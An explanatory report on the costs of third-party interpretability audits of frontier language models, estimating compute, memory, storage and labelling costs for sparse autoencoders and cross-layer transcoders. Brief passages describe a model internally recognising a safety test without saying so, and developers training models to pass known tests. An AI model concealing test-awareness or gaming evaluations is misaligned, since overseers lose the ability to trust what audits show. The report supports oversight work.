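# Compute, expertise and cost barriers to interpretability audits of frontier AI models

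## What an interpretability audit involves and who might carry one out

In an interpretability audit, someone other than an AI model's developer examines the model's internal workings to check a claim about its safety, such as the claim that it behaves the same way in a safety test as in ordinary use. In most safety testing, testers send the model questions and grade its answers. An interpretability auditor also studies the numbers the model computes while producing those answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit, which would check a developer's safety and security claims against many kinds of non-public information, including staff interviews and governance records. Examining the model's internals would be one part of that. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are especially hard to audit because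 their developers mostly keep the internals private and because their size makes most of the work more expensive.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may split "computation" into "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention component moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position using many simple units called neurons. Each component adds its result to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts that total into a probability for every possible next token.

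Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the lists of numbers that a layer produces for each token in a prompt. Gradients measure how much a small change in a weight or activation would alter a chosen result. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can compute the activations and gradients, which is why developers guard the weights most closely.

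Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the sentence, which the answer alone cannot show. An auditor faces the same problem whenever a model gives a safe answer for an unknown reason.

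Looking for a single neuron that stands for Texas is unreliable because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. On this view, "Texas" is a direction in the activations, a particular combination of values across the whole list, and no single entry means much. A direction that seems to stand for one concept is called a feature.

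### Dictionaries, graphs and probes

A dictionary is a learned list of features into which activations can be broken down. One common way to get a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation *x* as a weighted sum of features:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a feature's direction and each *a* is that feature's strength in the activation. Training penalises both errors in reconstructing the activation and the use of many features at once, so only a few of the *a*'s are nonzero for any one token, even though *n* may run to millions. At the end of the Dallas prompt, an SAE might reduce thousands of unreadable numbers to a few features, mainly "Texas" and "capital city".

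An SAE shows what an activation contains but not how the model arrived at it. A transcoder has the same sparse design, but it takes the input of a layer's MLP and imitates the output. It could therefore have a feature that switches on for "Dallas" and adds "Texas". In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features of one layer can contribute to every later layer as well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the imitation of layer ℓ as

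*ŷ*(ℓ) = *W*(1→ℓ)*a*(1) + *W*(2→ℓ)*a*(2) + … + *W*(ℓ→ℓ)*a*(ℓ)

where *a*(1) holds the strengths of the features at layer 1, and *W*(1→ℓ) is the table of weights that carries their contribution to layer ℓ. A model with *L* layers needs *L*(*L*+1)/2 of these tables, which is one reason why CLTs are expensive. In return, a chain of reasoning that passes through many layers shrinks to a few steps.

An attribution graph is a diagram of those steps for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and arrows connect features that affect each other. An arrow's strength is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second. If "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 0.5, "Dallas" contributes 2 to "Texas". Using a CLT with 30 million features, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from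 "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". They also found a shortcut that skipped the "Texas" step.

A probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier that learns to detect one chosen property from activations. To build one for Texas, a researcher would record activations from prompts about Texan cities and about cities elsewhere, then fit a classifier that separates the two sets. This takes little compute and no dictionary, but it needs labelled examples and can't reveal properties the researcher didn't think to look for.

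Newer tools change the balance of costs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found internal signs that the model had recognised a test when its written output gave no hint of this. Both copies start from the model under study, so the tool's size grows with that model's.

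Other researchers now doubt that dictionaries are necessary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted whether they would fire with 95% accuracy, though the comparison was with random text, most of which is unrelated to any given neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled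 examples, but they needed no training of their own. If these results carry over to frontier models, an auditor could avoid training a dictionary, which is one of the largest computing costs.

### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access lets an auditor only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets an auditor read or run computations on the model's weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box arrangements fall between the two, with the developer revealing some internal values, such as next-token probabilities.

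Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to query a model. There are so many possible inputs that a finite set of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. The auditor's choice of queries also biases the result, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's own explanations help little because they tend not to match the process that produced its answers. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see whether a dormant harmful ability returns. The auditor can also look directly for a relevant concept inside the model. In the paper's example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views, a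 black-box tester can only look for pandering in the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, while a white-box auditor can check whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the activations. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander on this point.

A weak classifier may miss information that the model uses, and finding information does not prove that the model uses it. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect, and they treat white-box access as necessary for rigour but not sufficient. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers in 2023 and concluded that simple querying was enough for many evaluations of the time. The case for examining a model's internals has grown stronger since then. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude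 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Testers who read only its text will therefore miss more of the reasoning behind it.

A developer can give an auditor white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor runs computations on the developer's servers, and secure rooms on the developer's premises. Both protect trade secrets, but the auditor has to work on the developer's machines, where the developer could log what the auditor examines.

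### The stages of an audit

Standards for auditing AI are still young, but the tools themselves suggest an order of work.

An interpretability audit begins with access, for which the auditor mainly needs permission. Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability is among the kinds of research that demand the most access, since it often requires modifying a model's internals as well as inspecting them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators also need information about the model and enough time with it. The developer has costs too, because its staff must set up safeguards and supervise the visit.

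The auditor then runs a large body of text through the model and records the activations. This requires chips, but the more distinctive requirement is storage, because every token produces a long list of numbers at every layer and the recordings soon take up far more space than the text. A probe needs far fewer recordings than a dictionary does.

Training the dictionary is the stage that needs the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues say that a CLT can require significant upfront cost and effort, which its owner then spreads over many uses. An auditor who examines a model only once can't spread the cost this way, and so has good reason to borrow the developer's dictionary if there is one. Borrowing saves a lot, but the auditor then relies on a tool built by the company being audited. An auditor with white-box access could, for example, check a borrowed dictionary by repeating a test from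 Ameisen and colleagues, who replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest CLT and found that the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

Someone then labels each feature by reading the passages of text in which it is most active and giving it a name, such as "Texas". For a handful of features, the cost is staff time. Millions are too many for people to label, so AI systems have to write the descriptions, as they did for neurons in the work of Tigges and colleagues, and the cost shifts back to chips.

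Tracing computations on chosen prompts depends above all on skilled people. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The pruning method of Ameisen and colleagues typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. This often leaves an analyst with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows to sort into meaningful groups. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another.

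A graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the auditor has to test any findings on the model itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such tests need few runs of the model and therefore little computing, but the auditor needs permission to change activations in the middle of a computation. An auditor who is only allowed to read internals cannot run them.

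Writing up an audit takes staff time and also requires permission. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence what outside assessors publish when the work draws on non-public information. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state the auditor's access and methods, because the findings are hard to interpret otherwise.

The price of an audit depends heavily on the claim it examines. An audit with a narrow question could use a probe and skip the dictionary, the labels and the graphs. The developers' own teams have moved some way in this direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic.

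### Possible auditors

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator and an outside regulator as the typical black-box one. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only query models. Several kinds of organisation might still carry out white-box audits.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced AI. Both have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to be the main auditors.

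The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the clearest legal claim to white-box access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to require a developer to provide model weights and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, so long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission may also order the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

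Private and non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already assess frontier models by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that such organisations do most of the auditing, while governments set the rules and supervise them. These evaluators' weakness is that they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Academics have the least leverage over developers. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers were dropping some projects on the most capable systems because they could not get enough access to suitable models. Academics can practise every technical stage of an audit on open-weight models without permission, if they can pay for the chips.

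## Calculating the computing cost from the size of the model

Anyone who knows a model's dimensions can estimate how much computing it takes to train a dictionary for it, before asking the developer for access. The estimate depends on the number of features in the dictionary, the amount of text it is trained on, and the number and width of the model's layers. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. Dividing by a chip's speed gives chip time, usually counted in H100-hours (hours of use of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip), and multiplying that by the rental price gives the cost. These estimates are rough, and the few measured training runs suggest that they are also too low, sometimes by a lot.

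### Two formulas

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a dictionary is multiplying activations by large tables of weights. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about 4 more FLOP per weight, 2 for the weight's own gradient and 2 for passing the error back to the previous stage. The usual rule of thumb is therefore 6 FLOP per weight per token.

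Let *T* be the number of tokens in the training text, *F* the number of features, *L* the number of layers in the model, and *d* the activation width, which is how many numbers a layer produces for one token.

An SAE for a single layer has two tables. The encoder reads an activation and works out how active each feature is, which takes *F*·*d* weights. The decoder holds the directions of the features and rebuilds the activation from them, which takes another *F*·*d*. Multiplying the total by 6 FLOP and by the number of tokens gives

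SAE training cost ≈ 12 · *T* · *F* · *d*

In a CLT, let *F* count the features of all layers together. The encoder still has *F*·*d* weights, because each feature reads from only one layer. The decoder is much larger, because a feature needs a separate direction for every layer it can write to. The average is (*L*+1)/2 directions per feature, or roughly *L*/2 in a deep model, so

CLT training cost ≈ 6 · *T* · *F* · *d* · (1 + *L*/2)

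The 1 in the brackets stands for the encoder and the *L*/2 for the decoder. In a model with 60 layers, the decoder accounts for about 97% of the arithmetic.

Actual training methods depart a little from the formula. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, count only 4 FLOP per encoder weight, since training doesn't need to pass the error back through the encoder into the model under study. But their method runs the decoder a second time in each step to revive "dead" features, which have stopped responding to any text, and this nearly doubles the total.

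### Checking the CLT formula

Ameisen and colleagues published two estimates for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. For the version with 2 billion parameters (26 layers, activation width 2,304), they estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰. For the version with 9 billion parameters (42 layers, width 3,584), they estimated 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for a CLT with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens, and the formula gives 7.1 × 10²¹.

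They convert these totals to about 210 and 3,844 H100-hours by assuming that the chips run at 50% efficiency. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so at 50% efficiency it performs about 1.78 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. Anthropic's numbers are also estimates, so the close match confirms only that the formula counts the same arithmetic, not that the chips reach 50% efficiency.

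One measured run allows a check on that. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library for training CLTs and reports training one on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model. The CLT had 65,536 features in each of 16 layers and was trained on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on a server with eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. With an activation width of 2,048, the formula gives 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which should take just under 20 H100-hours at 50% efficiency. The real run used seven times as many, so by this count the chips ran at about 7% of their maximum speed.

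Data movement probably explains much of the gap. In Anthropic's setup, each chip stores some of the features and computes a partial prediction for every layer, and the chips must add these predictions together before any of them can continue. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT does the same arithmetic per chip as a set of ordinary transcoders but needs *L* times as much network bandwidth. Chips cost rent even while they wait for data. An engineering team experienced with large clusters might get near 50%, but a public body training its first CLT would be wise to budget for something closer to the run on Llama.

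### A worked example at frontier scale

Suppose a frontier model has 61 layers and an activation width of 7,168. These numbers are chosen to resemble those of the largest open-weight models, because developers of closed models rarely publish theirs. Anything calculated from these assumptions is also hypothetical.

An SAE with 1 million features, trained on one layer with 3 billion tokens, would need

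12 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ × 7,168 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or roughly 145 H100-hours at 50% efficiency. A single server with eight H100s could do this in less than a day.

For the CLT, take the size of the largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens. On the assumed model it would have 30 million × 7,168 × 31.5 ≈ 6.8 trillion parameters, and training it would need

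6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (6.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or roughly 365,000 H100-hours. That is about 2,500 times as much as the SAE.

An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the SAE would cost about $430 and the CLT about $1.1 million. If the chips ran at 7% efficiency, as in the run on Llama, the CLT would take about 2.5 million H100-hours and cost about $7.5 million.

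Prices vary with the seller and the contract. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put transactions with smaller cloud companies at $2.74 an hour, against a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page updated in October 2026. A public body that had to buy from Amazon on those terms would pay about $2.2 million for the CLT.

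Prices also change quickly. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025, and has stayed near there. But SemiAnalysis listed H100s without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. An auditor with a fixed deadline might worry more about getting the chips than about their price.

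Newer chips would not lower the bill at current prices. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, but EconoTimes put its rental price at $9.52 an hour, which is 3.2 times the H100's price.

Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, cost far less than a CLT because they need only two tables of weights per layer. With the same 30 million features and 16 billion tokens, a full set would take about 23,000 H100-hours and cost around $68,000. CLTs can still be worth the money because they need fewer features to reach the same quality. Ameisen and colleagues found that for the same training cost, CLTs did better than ordinary transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others. They add that another group might reasonably prefer ordinary transcoders because they are easier to build.

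Training a probe takes very little compute. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 labelled prompts of 200 tokens each, and the model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so recording the activations would take 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than a quarter of an H100-hour. Fitting the classifier adds little to this. The labelled examples are likely to cost much more than the chip time.

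### Savings from sparse kernels

The $1.1 million cost includes a huge number of multiplications by zero, because the standard method multiplies the whole decoder table even though perhaps a few hundred of the CLT's 30 million features are active for any one token. A sparse kernel is a low-level program that looks up only the directions of the active features, scales them and adds them together.

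If 300 features are active, the decoder's arithmetic falls by a factor of 100,000, but the encoder must still check every feature to find out which are active. The remaining arithmetic is therefore roughly the encoder's. Ameisen and colleagues had not built such kernels, but estimated that the kernels could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to *L*/2. For the assumed frontier model, that would mean about 12,000 H100-hours and $35,000.

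A cost calculated from model size is not yet reliable enough to budget on, because training time may not fall in proportion to the arithmetic. Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers, and timed several versions of the decoder on 128 chips. By their formulas, ignoring inactive features cuts the arithmetic in a training step more than fiftyfold, but the time per step fell only from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, a speedup of 2.9 times.

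Part of even this gain came from dividing the decoder differently among the chips, which cut the time to 0.552 seconds while the chips still multiplied all the zeros. Before the change, each chip computed a full-size output from its own features, and the chips had to combine these large results over the network. Afterwards, each chip computed one slice of the output from all features, so the chips only had to exchange the short list of active features. Skipping the inactive features then saved another third of the time.

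A speedup of 2.9 would bring the frontier CLT down to about 126,000 H100-hours, or $370,000. The speedup could be larger, since the assumed model has more layers and a wider dictionary than the one in the experiment. Draye and colleagues also found that sparse decoding helps more as dictionaries get wider. With 8 features for every number in the activation, it was faster than the standard method only when fewer than about 20 features were active per token. With 32 features per number, the break-even point rose to about 100 active features. The frontier CLT would have nearly 70 features per number.

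Sparse kernels also restrict the choice of training method. Anthropic's CLTs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which switches a feature on when its value passes a learned threshold. The number of active features therefore varies by token, which complicates a sparse kernel, and the training signal also reaches some inactive features. TopK instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the others to zero. Zhuo and colleagues pool the features of all layers and keep the 360 strongest for each token, so their kernel always handles a list of the same length. Draye and colleagues keep JumpReLU, and their software switches to sparse decoding partway through training, once few enough features are active.

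### Memory and storage

Sparse kernels don't reduce the memory requirement, because a feature that is inactive on one token may be active on the next. Training typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Four hold 16-bit copies of the weight and its gradient, four hold a more precise copy of the weight, and eight hold two running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each adjustment. With 6.8 trillion parameters, the frontier CLT would need about 108 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the CLT would fill more than 1,350 of them, not counting the memory needed for the computation itself.

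A public body with a small cluster therefore can't make up for its size by letting the job run longer. The job needs over a thousand chips at once, joined by a fast network, even though 1,350 of them at 50% efficiency would finish in 11 days. If sparse kernels ever delivered their full saving, the same chips would finish in nine hours, but the auditor would still have to rent all of them. The auditor could reduce the number of chips by storing the running averages in ordinary server memory or a less precise format, with some loss of speed or accuracy. About 770 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, would also be enough, but at the $6.88 an hour that EconoTimes reported, they would cost around $5,300 an hour in total, against $4,000 for the H100s.

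The SAE in the example has about 14 billion parameters and would fit on three H100s. For a public body, the difference between three chips and 1,350 may matter more than the difference in price. Many university groups can get one server, but a cluster that large requires a procurement process.

The activations also have to be stored. A CLT is trained on the input and output of the MLP at every layer, which take up 28,000 terabytes for 16 billion tokens, 61 layers and a width of 7,168, at two bytes per number. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month (an assumed price, close to what large cloud companies charge), keeping the data for two months would cost about as much as training the CLT. The SAE needs the activations of only one layer for 3 billion tokens, which take up 43 terabytes.

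Draye and colleagues cut the storage needed for their Llama run from about 20 terabytes to around 4 by storing the activations in 8-bit form and then compressing them. The 8-bit form introduced an error of 12.5% into the stored activations. A comparable reduction at frontier scale would still leave more than 5 petabytes of data to store.

The other option is to store almost nothing. Zhuo and colleagues ran the model alongside the training and kept the activations in a 163,840-token buffer, which they refilled before each batch. For the assumed frontier model, a buffer of that size would take less than 300 gigabytes. This takes more computing, because every new training run has to produce the activations again. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, one pass over 16 billion tokens takes about 1,800 H100-hours, which is small compared with 365,000 H100-hours.

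The real figure could be several times higher. To mix text from many sources, Zhuo and colleagues kept at most 512 tokens from each passage and discarded the rest. An auditor who did the same with passages of 4,096 tokens would have to run the model on eight times as much text. This would take over 14,000 H100-hours, more than training the CLT itself would take with ideal sparse kernels.

Streaming also helps outside auditors, because a developer that lets them run computations on its servers may well refuse to let them copy petabytes of its model's activations elsewhere.

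### Labels

To label a feature, an auditor first has to find the passages that activate it most. Draye and colleagues search about 10 million tokens for these passages, and even for 30 million features the search would take only a few H100-hours. Using a language model to read the passages is the expensive part.

Published prices for labelling the features of language models are hard to find. The nearest figure comes from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), which studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jedryszek and Crook showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 five stretches of protein sequence, four that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. If Claude can do this reliably, the feature probably stands for something recognisable. Testing 141 features took 5,640 requests and cost $28.76,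 or about $0.20 per feature, at a bulk rate of half the normal price.

This paid for testing whether features were interpretable, with 40 requests for each. Writing a description took one more request per feature, which the total leaves out. If that request cost about the same as one of the others, a description would come to half a cent. Both prices add up quickly at frontier scale:

| | 1 million features (SAE) | 30 million features (CLT) |
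|---|---|---|
| One request per feature, for a description only | about $5,000 | about $150,000 |
| 40 requests per feature, to test it | about $200,000 | about $6 million |
| Training the dictionary, at 50% efficiency | about $430 | about $1.1 million |

Even the cheapest labels for the SAE would cost more than ten times as much as training it. Describing a language-model feature might require longer passages or a stronger model, so these prices could be far off in either direction.

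Jedryszek and Crook also found that it is easy to budget too little. They first estimated the length of Claude's answers from a batch of clear features, but the actual length was 2.2 times as great because Claude wrote much more about ambiguous ones. Only 17 of the 141 features passed the test, so each interpretable feature found cost $1.69. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were present did slightly better than Claude, so passing the test was weak evidence that a feature stood for anything more complicated.

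An audit can avoid most of this expense by labelling features only when they appear in an analysis. This does not work when searching for unexpected features, because the auditor cannot know in advance which labels will matter.

### Attribution graphs

The compute needed to produce a graph depends mainly on the length of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues go through the active features one at a time and, for each, run a calculation backwards through the model to see what influenced it. They report that the compute grows in proportion to the number of active features, and that these backward calculations account for most of it. They give no price, but these facts are enough for an estimate.

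For a prompt of 50 tokens with 100 active features per token, the graph needs 5,000 backward passes, each over 50 tokens. If the model again uses 100 billion parameters per token, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the passes take 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than two minutes on one H100 and costs about 8 cents. This probably overestimates the computation, because the backward passes skip the MLPs. A thousand such graphs would still cost less than $100, far less than paying an analyst to read them.

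Doubling the number of tokens in a prompt doubles both the number of active features and the length of each pass, so the cost quadruples. A full graph would cost about $33 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about $3,300 for one of 10,000. The transcript of an AI agent at work can easily reach 100,000 tokens, and a full graph of it would cost about $330,000. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the model's output and follow only the most influential features, stopping once they have explored a set number. This limits the cost, but an auditor who does it may miss an influence spread over many weak features.

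### Trial runs and new versions

The formulas estimate the computing needed for a single successful run. Training a dictionary usually takes several runs, because the effect of some settings is only clear at the end. With JumpReLU, the researcher sets a penalty on active features and cannot predict how many will remain active. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features per token and ended with 452, even after tuning the penalty over repeated runs. In that CLT, 41% of the features were dead, so much of the computing had gone into features that did nothing. With their own TopK method, which fixes the number of active features in advance, about 3% were dead.

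A trial run with a tenth of the features and a tenth of the tokens costs 1% as much as the full run. But settings that work in a small trial may not suit the full run, and each repeat of the full run would add another $1.1 million. A developer's team that has trained many dictionaries will need fewer attempts than an auditor who is new to the work.

A dictionary also fits only the model whose activations it was trained on, so its features may not match a new version of the model. If the developer only fine-tunes the model lightly, most features might remain usable, and an auditor could continue training the old dictionary. After a full retraining, the auditor would probably have to pay to train a new one. If the developer released a fully retrained model every six months, the CLT in the example would cost about $2.2 million a year, excluding trial runs, labels and storage.

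### How far the estimates can move

Training cost is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens, so modest changes in both have a large combined effect. For a CLT on the assumed frontier model, at 50% efficiency and $2.95 per H100-hour:

| Features | Training tokens | H100-hours | Cost | H100s needed for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 billion | 760 | $2,200 | 45 |
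| 5 million | 3 billion | 11,400 | $34,000 | 230 |
| 30 million | 16 billion | 365,000 | $1.1 million | 1,350 |
| 100 million | 50 billion | 3.8 million | $11 million | 4,500 |

The number of tokens is the easier of the two to choose. Zhuo and colleagues, whose largest CLTs had about 1.2 million features, stopped at 3.2 billion tokens because the error had levelled off by then. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for a CLT with 10 million features, the largest they trained on their 18-layer research model. They increase training somewhat more slowly than the number of features, which they call a best guess.

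The dimensions of closed models are undisclosed, which adds further uncertainty. The cost of a CLT grows with both the width and the number of layers, so the 30-million-feature CLT would cost about $4.8 million for a model with 120 layers and a width of 16,384, more than four times as much. The formula does not include the total number of parameters, which gets most of the public attention. Many large models send each token through only a small part of their weights, and such a model can have a trillion parameters without being especially deep or wide. An auditor with white-box access would learn the dimensions on the first day, but a government has to set its budget before then.

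The hardest number to choose is how many features are enough. With 360 features active per token, the largest CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained failed to reproduce 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs. Each doubling of the number of features reduced this error by about 11%, with no sign of levelling off between roughly 300,000 and 1.2 million features. If the trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features, or some 90 million for a model with only 8 billion parameters. This estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend measured over only a fourfold range. The researchers write that the cost of training kept them from testing larger CLTs.

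Doubling the number of features that can be active at once also lowered the error, by about 9%. This requires little extra compute but gives the analyst more features to read for every token.

Even a low error would not assure an auditor that a dictionary has the feature they need, because the error is an average over ordinary text and the concept they are looking for may be rare. A dictionary could reproduce nearly all of a model's activity and still lack a feature for recognising a safety test, while a much smaller one trained on well-chosen text might have it.

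## What developers report spending on interpreting their own models

Developers have described several large interpretability projects in enough detail to compare with the calculations above. They rarely give a price, but they usually report the number of features and training tokens, and sometimes the storage used or the compute as a share of a model's training compute. The dollar figures below convert those amounts at 50% efficiency and $2.95 per H100-hour, so they are rough estimates of what the same work would cost someone renting chips in late 2026.

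### One layer of a closed model

The two best-known projects of 2024 each covered a single layer of a commercial model. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. The activations came from five-sixths of the way through the model, where the researchers expected many features not yet specialised in predicting the next token. Only 7% of the SAE's features were dead.

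To measure how much the sparse autoencoder (SAE) missed, OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the damage from substituting the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. On that measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance, but zeroing the activations hurts a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. An auditor who borrows a developer's SAE would need to know which measure the developer used. The activity the SAE missed may also underlie some of the abilities that set a frontier model apart from weaker ones.

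OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's dimensions. If its activations are as wide as GPT-3's, at 12,288 numbers, the SAE formula gives 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 53,000 H100-hours. That would cost about $156,000, before the cost of running GPT-4 over the text. OpenAI needed less computation than this because it wrote sparse kernels, which can in theory cut the work of training an SAE to a sixth. The researchers split the SAE 512 ways across their chips and say a naive implementation could have been ten times slower. Even so, they lacked the compute to train it until the error levelled off.

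Their smaller experiments suggest that the compute needed to train an SAE rises quickly with its number of features. For GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew as the number of features to the power of 0.65. Ten times as many features would therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. SAEs trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more features to reach the same error.

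Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time. The largest had 34 million features, but 65% were dead, which left about 12 million. In the next largest, with 4 million features, 35% were dead. An eightfold increase in size thus produced only about four times as many working features. All three SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

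Nobody outside Anthropic can work out from the paper what this work cost. The researchers set the length of the largest run to fit a fixed computing budget, but Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, for safety and competitive reasons. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the one layer they studied, and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than it took to train the model.

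### Every layer of a small model

Google DeepMind instead covered small models thoroughly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 family, with over 30 million features. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. In the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, the SAEs cover three points in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream (the running total of the layers' outputs). In the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, they cover only the residual stream, at three of the 46 layers.

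Training the sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. The public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts this at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used by a larger model that helped train Gemma. OpenAI reported 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, so the project took at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 35,000 H100-hours ($104,000).

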